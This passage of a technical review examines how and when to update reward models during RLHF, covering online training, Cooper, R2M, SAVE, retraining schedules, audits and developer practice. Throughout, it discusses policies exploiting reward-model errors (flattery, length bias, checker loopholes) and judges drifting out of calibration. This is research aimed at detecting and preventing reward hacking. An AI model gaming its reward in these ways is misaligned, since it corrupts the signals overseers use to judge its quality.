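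The correction rounds tested the reward only on policies trained for a fixed number of steps $N$, written $F_N(\theta,\mu_0)$ in the notation used for restarts. A much longer run can reach behavior that none of those policies showed and that the correction comparisons therefore don't cover. A reward model can thus be stable for one length of policy training and fail at another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as in the correction rounds.

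## Can the reward model be updated at every step?

A reward model that is retrained only between policy runs stays fixed while the policy goes through thousands of updates. Developers can instead update the reward model at every step, and researchers have done this with policies of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The computation is manageable, but labels are a harder problem because someone or something has to judge, at every step, answers the policy has only just learned to give. In these experiments, the labels come from a simulated rater, a program that checks mathematical answers, or the reward model's own scores.

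### Fresh labels after every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four training algorithms at Google DeepMind on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The experiments replaced human raters with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This reward model scored two answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability of choosing each one, and picked one at random with those probabilities. Each algorithm received these choices in batches of 64, up to about 200,000 in total.

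Offline training collects all its choices on the initial policy's answers, then fits one reward model and trains the policy against it. Periodic training pauses after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, to fit a new reward model to all the choices so far and train a policy from the original starting point. That policy then generates the next answers. Wolf and colleagues found that this combination of pooled data and restarts worked well.

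Online training updates the reward model and the policy in turn, without restarting either. In each round, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two randomly chosen answers per prompt. The reward model takes one gradient step on these choices. The policy then takes two steps using scores from the updated reward model, one on the same prompts and one on 64 new prompts that need no labels. The policy therefore takes twice as many gradient steps as the reward model, and neither converges before the other changes.

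The fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration, is online training with a better way of choosing which answers to compare. It adds 100 small scoring networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. For each prompt, it selects the pair of answers for which these networks' predictions vary most. If half of them give an answer a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero, and one more label would change little because all the networks already predict a toss-up. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the policy's answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are not worth comparing because they mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "Positive" and "Neutral".

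With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and plain online training also beat offline training, but *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, describes their results as helpful but not enough to close the gap. The tenfold reduction in choices therefore comes from online updating and directed exploration together, and Asghari and colleagues don't report a figure for online updating alone.

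Comparing plain online training with the full method isolates the effect of exploration fairly well, since the two differ mainly in which answers the rater compares. The comparison between periodic and online training is harder to interpret. The online policy learns partly from the best and worst of 16 answers, while the periodic one learns from two random answers. Online training also takes extra steps on unlabeled prompts and adds a constant to the learning signal. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

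According to Asghari and colleagues, periodic training improves as the period gets shorter, until retraining from scratch so often becomes impractical. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite, but they reused old comparisons, while Asghari and colleagues collected new labels on the latest policy's answers in each period. Both findings make sense if frequent updates help mostly because they add new labels.

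The paper also projects that the full method with a million choices would match offline training with a billion, but this extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data. As The Weekly Salt points out, the study also depends on one simulator. That simulator both supplies the labels and scores the final answers, so answers that fit its quirks are counted as better.

A simulated rater also answers immediately. With human raters, training would have to pause for 64 judgments before each round of updates, or about 310 times for 20,000 choices. A developer could continue training while people answered, but the labels would then be for the behavior of a slightly older policy.

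### Why earlier online training collapsed

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Going back to a saved policy or lowering the learning rate limited the damage, but both remedies gave weaker results than the one Asghari and colleagues adopted. They added a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the learning signal for an answer $y$ compared with another answer $y'$:

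$$s(y,y')=P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the reward model's prediction that a rater would choose $y$. Training multiplies the signal by the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, so a positive signal makes $y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The algorithm uses every pair in both orders. If $y$ has an 80% chance of winning, the two signals without the constant are +0.3 and −0.3, which sum to zero. Adding an invented constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 makes them +0.35 and −0.25, which sum to 0.10, or $2\varepsilon$. The gap between the two answers' signals is still 0.6, but the update now favors the pair as a whole over everything else the policy might have written.

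The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't establish why training collapsed. One plausible cause is that a negative signal lowers an answer's probability without determining which other answers become more likely. An answer's log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so repeated negative signals can keep changing the policy long after the answer has become rare. Some of the lost probability may go to text the reward model has never scored.

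The policy samples each token of its candidate answers from only the five most likely tokens, so on average the constant $\varepsilon$ moves probability from the other tokens to these five. This would protect the policy from drifting into incoherent text. In textbook policy-gradient training, by contrast, a constant like $\varepsilon$ would make no difference on average, because its effects cancel out over all the answers the policy might give.

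The constant contains no information about which answers are good, so it can't have corrected the reward model's ranking. The collapse therefore probably came more from the policy's update rule than from overoptimization, although the constant may also have slowed the policy's movement toward overrated answers. Either way, training could collapse even with fresh labels at every step.

### Labels from an answer checker

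In mathematics, a program can supply the labels. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 problems and updated a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model at every step. The reward model reads the problem, a reference answer and the policy's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct.

Each update trains the reward model on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution comes from the current policy and has passed Math-Verify, a rule-based checker. Another language model rewrites that solution to end in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the new answer doesn't match the correct one.

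This procedure is roundabout because the checker, Math-Verify, often rejects correct solutions. On a test set, it accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct. It rejected 738, but 204 of those were also correct, because it often fails to extract an answer written in an unexpected format. An acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a solution is correct, but treating every rejected solution as a negative would have mislabeled more than a quarter of them.

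With a frozen reward model, the larger policy's accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1. The results table lists a score of 29.7%, so the decline apparently continued. When the reward model kept learning, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%.

The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematical tests, recalculated from the individual scores. (The paper prints 38.9% for the larger policy with a frozen reward model, but the five scores average 29.2%.)

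| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Answer checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Updating the reward model made it usable for training, which it otherwise was not. But Cooper needs the checker at every step, so the fairer comparison is with training directly on the checker's outputs, and the gain over that is only about half a point. The reward model can still help by recognizing correct solutions that the checker rejects. On the test set for verifiers, the reward model was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

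The updates hardly changed that accuracy, which stayed near 89.7% throughout training. That test uses a fixed set of solutions, so it can't show whether the reward model got better at scoring what this policy had learned to write, though the stable training suggests that it did.

Hong and colleagues never use the policy's own wrong solutions as negative examples, even if the reward model scored them highly. If none of the policy's solutions to a problem passes the checker, they skip that problem in the reward-model update. The reward model therefore learns about an exploit only indirectly, from correct solutions in the policy's current style and altered copies of them.

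### Labels from the reward model's own scores

Conversation and summarization have no answer checker, and human judgments at every step are expensive. Two recent methods update the reward model with neither.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's final-layer hidden states as an extra input. A hidden state is a list of numbers that a language model computes for each token and uses to predict the next one. A small attention module in the reward model extracts what is useful for scoring from these states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the answer. The information from the policy starts with no weight and gains influence as training proceeds.

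Training updates only the reward model's attention module and final scoring layer, so each update takes little compute. At each step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second loss term spreads out the scores among these answers, because late in training the answers become so similar that their scores are nearly equal.

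The table shows some of the results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The win rates are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts.

| Reward model | Everyday instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on existing labels, then frozen | 32.2% | 67.3% |
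| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M, with hidden states and updates | 38.2% | 81.6% |

When Huang and colleagues updated the reward model on its own rankings, without hidden states, results improved slightly on instructions but fell by more than eight points on summaries. Further training on existing labels had much the same effect, so the self-made labels may not have caused the drop on summaries. Using hidden states without updates made both results worse. The large gains appeared only when hidden states and updates were combined.

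The reward model also became more accurate on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers. Its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and to 78.6% with another. This improvement needs some explanation, because no new labels were added.

A model can learn something true from its own imperfect labels if its mistakes are random. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. A refit to thousands of these rankings can pick up the regularity behind the correct ones, because random mistakes contain no pattern to learn. Hidden states may make that regularity easier to find. But if the mistakes share a cause, such as a bias toward long answers, the refit learns that bias too. Overoptimization produces errors with a shared cause, because the policy moves toward whatever the reward model consistently overrates.

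Hidden states thus give the reward model new information about an answer, but not about whether people would like it. They make the score depend on the policy as well as the text, so two versions of the policy can receive different scores for the same sentence.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the reward model labels answers but keeps the model's inputs the same. Its method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. SAVE labels answers that score above this prediction as positive examples and those below it as negative. Early in training it drops answers that score close to the prediction, and later it keeps more of them. The update then moves both groups' scores further from the prediction.

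SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. Ordinary further training on labeled comparisons reached 76.4%. Freezing the policy and updating only the reward model gave averages of 76.4% and 76.5%, so around half of the small gain didn't depend on the policy learning at the same time.

Small changes to the labeling rule had larger effects. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as R2M does but without hidden states, left the average at 76.0% and 76.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to groups of equally good answers, because the rule still trains the reward model to score one above another, perhaps for its formatting. Splitting each group at its own average score gave much worse averages of 69.0% and 68.6%, probably because some answers always fall below their group's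 average, even if all of them are excellent. When the dividing line is a learned prediction instead, the whole group can fall on one side of it, and SAVE then discards the prompt.

Policies trained alongside SAVE also improved, though unevenly. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate for the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 51.7% with a frozen reward model to 53.3%. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, it rose from 16.3% to 17.9%, but the raw win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.6%. When Wang and colleagues retested R2M, it also raised the smaller policy's adjusted rate but lowered its raw rate to 21.1%.

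The experimenters also trained a new policy with the finished reward model. This gave the best length-adjusted rates for both policies, 54.2% and 20.2%. The reward model's improvements carried over to a policy it had not learned alongside, so a developer could get the benefit without updating the reward model during the final run.

### Tracking the policy and tracking the truth

SAVE's theory describes a contest in which the policy searches for answers that expose the reward model's weaknesses and the reward model learns to correct them. The first half is plausible, since optimization does find overrated answers. But SAVE can label those answers incorrectly. An overrated answer tends to score above the predicted average, so SAVE counts it as a positive example and raises its score further.

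A developer could update the reward model at every step using the current policy's newest answers, but whether the update corrects the reward model's errors depends on who labels those answers. In a hypothetical example, a reward model adds one point for flattery, so a flattering answer of true quality 2 scores 3, while a plain answer of quality 2.5 scores 2.5. If the reward model labels its own data, it marks the flattering answer as better, and the update widens the half-point gap. A person who judged quality accurately would choose the plain answer, and the update would narrow the gap.

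The follower in strategic classification makes the second kind of update. After each move by the agents, it refits to data in which the outcomes are correct. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for the score of an answer, $U(y)$ for its true value and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ for the reward model before the update. With squared error, refitting to the truth and refitting to the reward model's own scores give

$$\theta_{\text{truth}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(U(y)-r_\theta(y))^2\big],\qquad \theta_{\text{self}}=\arg\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y)-r_\theta(y))^2\big]$$

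Both refits average over answers from the current policy $\mu$, so both depend on the policy. But the second fits the reward model to the old model's own scores, which $\theta_{\text{old}}$ already matches perfectly, so $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is always a solution.

In the earlier regression example, refitting to the true outcomes cut the scorer's loss from 2.0 to 0.40. If the scorer instead refits to its own predictions, its initial weight of 1 already fits them exactly, so the loss stays at 2.0 even if it refits after every move.

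R2M and SAVE stretch the differences between old scores rather than copying the scores exactly, which would increase the loss in this one-feature model. If each refit were trained toward predictions 10% larger than the last, the first refit would raise the weight to 1.1 and the loss to about 2.4. Large networks can do better because, unlike a single weight, they can average out scattered mistakes, but they still can't detect a mistake present in all their labels.

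None of the outside tests of these two methods measures this directly. UltraFeedback and the six benchmarks consist of fixed answers, mostly from other models, so they may not include the policy's own exploits. The win rates are based on the trained policies' answers, but the judges were language models, which may share some of the reward model's preferences. A more direct test would collect accurate judgments of answers the policy gives late in training and compare them with the reward model's scores before and after each update.

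Of the methods that update at every step, the online training by Asghari and colleagues comes closest to the follower in the theory, because every update includes new judgments of the current policy's answers from the source that defines quality in that experiment. But the reward model takes one gradient step per batch instead of refitting fully. The theorem for a fast reward model requires it to approach its best fit before the policy moves again, which updating at every step doesn't guarantee.

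## How should a retraining schedule be chosen?

Refreshing a reward model takes labels and computing time, and it is worthwhile only if the new one corrects errors that the policy would otherwise exploit. Developers can't calculate from theory how often that happens. The 2021 bound on epoch length, for example, contains constants that nobody can measure for a language model. Developers have to rely on experiments, and the results seem to conflict on whether frequent or rare refreshes work better.

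### Why the findings on intervals seem to conflict

Ackermann and colleagues got better results with longer intervals between refits, while Asghari and colleagues state that periodic retraining helps more when the period is shorter. Asghari and colleagues' claim has less evidence because they tested only one period. Ackermann and colleagues compared several intervals, though with a single random seed, and the shortest interval, 10,000 samples, did much worse than the rest.

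Both trends could be real, because the second project collected new labels for each refresh, while the first reused its old comparisons and reset the value network each time. The network needed about 20,000 samples to recover, so with an interval of 10,000 samples it was always reset before it recovered.

A simple invented model shows how this could reverse the best interval. Let $k$ be the number of samples between refreshes and $c$ the number that each refresh wastes. Suppose the harm from outdated labels grows by $a$ with every sample since the last refresh. The average loss per sample and the interval that minimizes it are then

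$$\text{loss}(k)=\frac{c}{k}+\frac{a\,k}{2},\qquad k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

With $c=20{,}000$ and $a=0.000004$, the best interval is 100,000 samples. Cutting $c$ to 5,000, perhaps by using an algorithm without a value network, such as GRPO, halves the best interval to 50,000. But if a refresh brings no new labels, the labels stay just as outdated, so the second term no longer depends on $k$ and the longest possible interval is best.

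This explanation is an inference, and neither paper tests it. A direct test would compare retraining intervals of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples, once with reweighted old labels and once with new labels on current answers, keeping the total number of labels the same. Each combination would be run over several seeds, with and without a value-network reset, and the KL reference would move at fixed times regardless of the interval. If the explanation is right, short intervals should do best with new labels and no reset, and long intervals with old labels and a reset. It would be wrong if long intervals did best in every condition.

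Two experiments outside reward modeling suggest that refreshing data more often does not always help. *PolicyLong* (2026), on training models to handle long texts, used the current model to refresh the training data in stages, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Going from one stage to two raised the average test score by 1.18 points, and adding stages kept helping up to four. A fifth stage brought no further gain, perhaps because each stage then had too little data. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), where models learn to predict their own behavior, refreshing the labels every 30, 62 or 125 steps had no observed benefit.

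### When to refresh

Counting policy steps is simple, but the same number of steps can move one policy much further than another. KL divergence measures the movement directly. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, quality depends on distance, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, so half the distance corresponds to a quarter of the divergence. A run that would reach a KL divergence of 20 therefore splits into two equal stages of 5 each, not 10, measured from the start of each stage.

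KL divergence can also stay tiny while accuracy falls sharply, as it did in the legal-reasoning study. None of the experiments covered so far compares scheduling by KL divergence with scheduling by steps, so the evidence for either is weak. A reasonable compromise is to refresh at a chosen KL divergence or after a maximum number of steps, whichever comes first. If the right KL limit is unclear, a low one is safer, because stopping too late loses more of the gain than stopping too early.

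The final run should take no more steps than the earlier ones, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a corrected reward can fail in a longer run.

A few rounds of retraining seem to provide most of the benefit. Gains became small after three rounds for most of the methods Wolf and colleagues tested. In a single-seed run by Ackermann and colleagues, the win rate was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

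A developer can retrain on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic did about once a week, or wait for evidence that the reward model has become less accurate (drift). Waiting avoids unnecessary retraining, but confirming drift requires labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, proved that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a well-calibrated judge on new data if it has no labels for that data. People's opinions can differ between two situations that produce the same answers and scores, and a method that uses only answers and scores cannot distinguish them.

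A developer can still use signals that need no labels to decide when to collect new ones. One is a growing gap between two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, as in the test by Bai and colleagues. Another comes from a language model that regularly checks the policy's answers for new undesirable patterns, as in the penalty method of Baldo and colleagues. A developer could also combine a fixed schedule with a trigger by auditing at regular intervals and retraining only after a bad audit. The argument for this is based on cost, since no experiment described here compares the triggers.

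### Which comparisons to train on

The evidence for labeling current answers is fairly strong, including a controlled comparison by Bai et al. and simulations by Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. Reusing old labels is much cheaper, but its benefit is less certain because the refits by Ackermann et al. came with other changes that also helped.

New training pairs may help less if the old reward model influenced which ones were chosen. Baldo and colleagues retrained their counseling reward model to correct the bad habits that their penalties had uncovered, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalty and the other answer triggered at least one. When a policy was trained against the new reward model, its scores again rose while its quality improved and then declined. Most of the bad habits it learned were new.

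The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so its errors could carry over into the new data if they weren't on the list of known exploits. The experiment shows that correcting the listed exploits isn't enough. It doesn't test fresh human comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

Some judges fail for reasons that updating them can't fix. In *RLVP* (2026), a model judged whether its own behavior had broken a rule, on tasks where every attempt failed. Its verdicts were useless as a training reward whether the judge was frozen or changed along with the policy. The judge caught every violation, but *RLVP* attributes the failure to its false-alarm rate of about 6%.

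Pooling comparisons from all rounds is the best-supported choice of training data. It beat the alternatives in simulations by Wolf and colleagues, though only with small models. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same approach for online RLHF, in which each round adds comparisons and refits the reward model to everything collected so far. The extra computation is modest at first. With 1,000 new comparisons per round and one pass over the pooled data each time, four rounds process 10,000 comparisons, compared with 4,000 when each round uses only new ones.

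The newest comparisons make up a shrinking share of the pool, a quarter in the fourth round and a tenth in the tenth. A developer might give them extra weight, but the simulations didn't test this. The developer should drop old comparisons only if they no longer reflect what it wants, for example after a change in the annotators' instructions.

### What to do with the policy

Restarting each run from the fine-tuned model is the safer default, though it takes more computing time. The evidence comes mainly from one set of simulations, in which policies that had overoptimized badly never recovered. Ackermann and colleagues needed 169 minutes on eight GPUs to train a policy with 1 billion parameters on 100,000 samples. At that rate, three such stages, each continuing from the last, take 507 minutes, while three runs that each restart and train on 300,000 samples take 1,521. Continuing makes sense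 if the developer can stop each run before quality falls, which requires measuring quality by something other than the reward model's score.

There is some evidence for moving the KL reference to the latest policy. This change accounted for most of the gain in the single-seed ablation by Ackermann and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues move it continuously by using a running average of the policy's parameters:

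$$\mu^{\text{ref}}_{t+1}=\eta\,\mu^{\text{ref}}_t+(1-\eta)\,\mu_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the policy after update $t$, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\eta=0.99$, for example, an old version's weight in the average halves about every 69 updates.

A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. The original reference keeps the policy near the answers that people compared at the start, so it seems prudent to move the reference only after the reward model has learned from labels on the policy's current answers. This is also an inference, and the gain in the ablation came without any new labels.

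In the same ablation, resetting the value network alone had almost no effect. After the reward model is refreshed, the old value network still predicts the previous reward model's scores, so some relearning is unavoidable. Freezing the policy while the value network learns from the first 20,000 samples might limit the damage, but this is untested.

### Measuring agreement after a refresh

Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether a retrained reward model matches human judgments more often than the old one did. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, its test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, even though the policy went on to exploit it in different ways.

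Testing each judge on answers from its own period can also mislead. Anthropic found that people's preferences between later policies' answers can be harder to predict, so a judge's measured agreement with human labels can fall even as the judge improves. A fair test compares the old and new judges on the same random sample of current answers, using human labels that neither has trained on.

The number of labels needed to estimate an agreement rate $p$ to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, is

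$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2},\qquad \frac{1.96^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.05^2}=384.2$$

A margin of 5 percentage points therefore requires about 385 labels if the agreement rate is 50%, which is the hardest rate to estimate. At 80%, 246 labels are enough. A margin of 2 points requires 2,401 labels at a 50% agreement rate. The formula assumes independent comparisons, so 385 comparisons from only 50 prompts would give a less precise estimate. A separate figure for medical questions would need its own sample.

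Two separate audits of 385 labels each can miss a modest change, because the margin of error on their difference is about 7 points in the worst case. Testing both judges on the same sample works better. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 385 comparisons, and people side with the new judge in 40 and the old one in 20. The new judge's agreement with people is then 5.2 points higher, with a margin of error of 3.9 points.

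Agreement concerns only which of two answers a judge prefers. A developer may also accept every answer that scores above a threshold, such as 2. Refitting a reward model on comparisons can shift all its scores by a constant without changing any ranking. The same threshold would then accept more or fewer answers.

Training the policy can invalidate a threshold even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge passes 90% of an early policy's good answers and 20% of its bad ones, and later passes 65% of a new policy's answers. The usual correction for the judge's errors estimates the share of good answers as

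$$\frac{0.65-0.20}{0.90-0.20}=64\%$$

But if the new policy has learned to write bad answers that pass 40% of the time, the true share is only 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies corrections for changes in the mix of good and bad answers. It assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, because evaluations commonly use the same judge and prompt throughout. Updating the judge breaks this assumption, and training a policy against the judge can break it too. Either change calls for new human labels on current answers.

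Adjusting a judge's probabilities can take far fewer labels than measuring its agreement precisely. Afrin and Shihab studied judges that state the probability that an answer is correct, on eight tasks including mathematics, coding and summarization. Corrections fitted on one task and applied to another had a harm rate of 34%. Corrections fitted on 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 9%. The second kind used temperature scaling, which replaces a stated probability $s$ with

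$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With $T=2$, a stated 90% becomes 75%. The method fits only one number, so a few labels can be enough. But because it always leaves 50% unchanged, it can't correct a judge whose 50% should be 30%.

Sixteen labels aren't enough to show that the corrected judge is reliable. Afrin and Shihab's test for proving that a transferred correction had failed had a power of only 0.13 even with 1,024 labels, so it would miss most real failures. They also tested their judges on a change of task rather than against a policy trained to exploit them, and such a policy could cause larger or less regular errors. When human labels are scarce, a developer can combine them with the verdicts of many language models. *DIAL* (2026) does this with up to 21 judges and performs well with few human comparisons.

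### What developers disclose

Published practice ranges from constant updating to none. The most frequent updates are in *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a language model from Moonshot AI. On tasks such as creative writing, the model acts as a critic, comparing its own answers using written criteria, and its verdicts supply the reward. The developers continuously update the critic during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers to problems with checkable solutions. They expect the critic's improved judgment on those problems to carry over to subjective ones. The description gives no update interval and no test of that transfer.

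Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternate between longer training stages in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. In each iteration, they first train a verifier that scores mathematical proofs, then train a proof generator that starts from the verifier's weights. The generator's proofs become training data for the next verifier. Human experts labeled proofs at first, but an automated process replaced them in the last two iterations.

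That process runs the verifier many times on each proof. If the verifier reports an error, further model calls check whether the error is real. A proof gets a low score only if enough analyses with that score pass this check, and full marks only if no analysis finds a real error. Repeated checking can catch mistakes that a single pass would miss, so the resulting labels contain more information than the verifier's usual score. In quality checks, the labels matched expert judgments well, but they would still miss an error that the verifier never reports.

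*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) takes the opposite approach for tasks that imitate office work. It uses a fine-tuned version of the model as the grader during training to keep scoring stable. The developers refine the grading criteria before training starts. Throughout training, they regularly audit records of the policy's behavior, use the findings to close loopholes in the training environments, and give no reward to confirmed exploits.

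*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model and collects no new labels. It trains the policy against the reward model last, so that the policy has less time to exploit it, and monitors progress with an outside test, Arena-Hard v2.

The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers check its judge for drift at each major version update and fine-tune the judge only if its performance has dropped substantially. For each check, experts label recent outputs and the developers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge helps select data and monitor the system, so its schedule isn't directly comparable with one for a reward model.

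Very different schedules have worked in these projects, but the projects also differ in their tasks, labels and models, so comparing them doesn't establish which schedule is best.

### A schedule for 10,000 labels

The following schedule is an untested illustration. It assumes a budget of 10,000 human comparisons, no automatic answer checker, and enough computing power to train the policy three times.

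| Stage | Answers that people compare | Training labels | Audit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Fine-tuned model's | 4,000 | 385 |
| First refresh | First policy's | 1,500 | 385 |
| Second refresh | Second policy's | 1,500 | 385 |
| After the last run | Third policy's | 0 | 385 |
| Reserve | Decided later | 1,460 in total | |

The first reward model gets 4,000 labels, twice the rough minimum that Gao and colleagues found. Refreshing the reward model twice allows three policy runs. Each run ends at a KL limit chosen in a small pilot, or after a fixed maximum number of steps.

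At each refresh, the developer sets the audit labels aside and trains a new reward model on all the training labels collected so far, 5,500 at the first refresh and 7,000 at the second. Both the old and the new reward model then score the audit comparisons. If the new one does no better, the developer should check where its preferences differ from people's before starting another policy run. If it does better, the developer uses the audit labels to recalibrate any threshold, then restarts the policy from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the KL reference.

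The reserved labels can cover an extra refresh if an audit goes badly. Otherwise, 385 of them could be used to compare the third policy's answers directly with the second's. If people chose the third policy's answers less than about 55% of the time, the sample wouldn't show that the last refresh had helped.

This plan wouldn't work with a budget of only 1,000 labels, because the four audits alone require 1,540. A developer with that budget could use an existing reward model, as *Rufus-Air* does, and keep it frozen. They could then stop training the policy early and spend the labels comparing a few saved versions of it.
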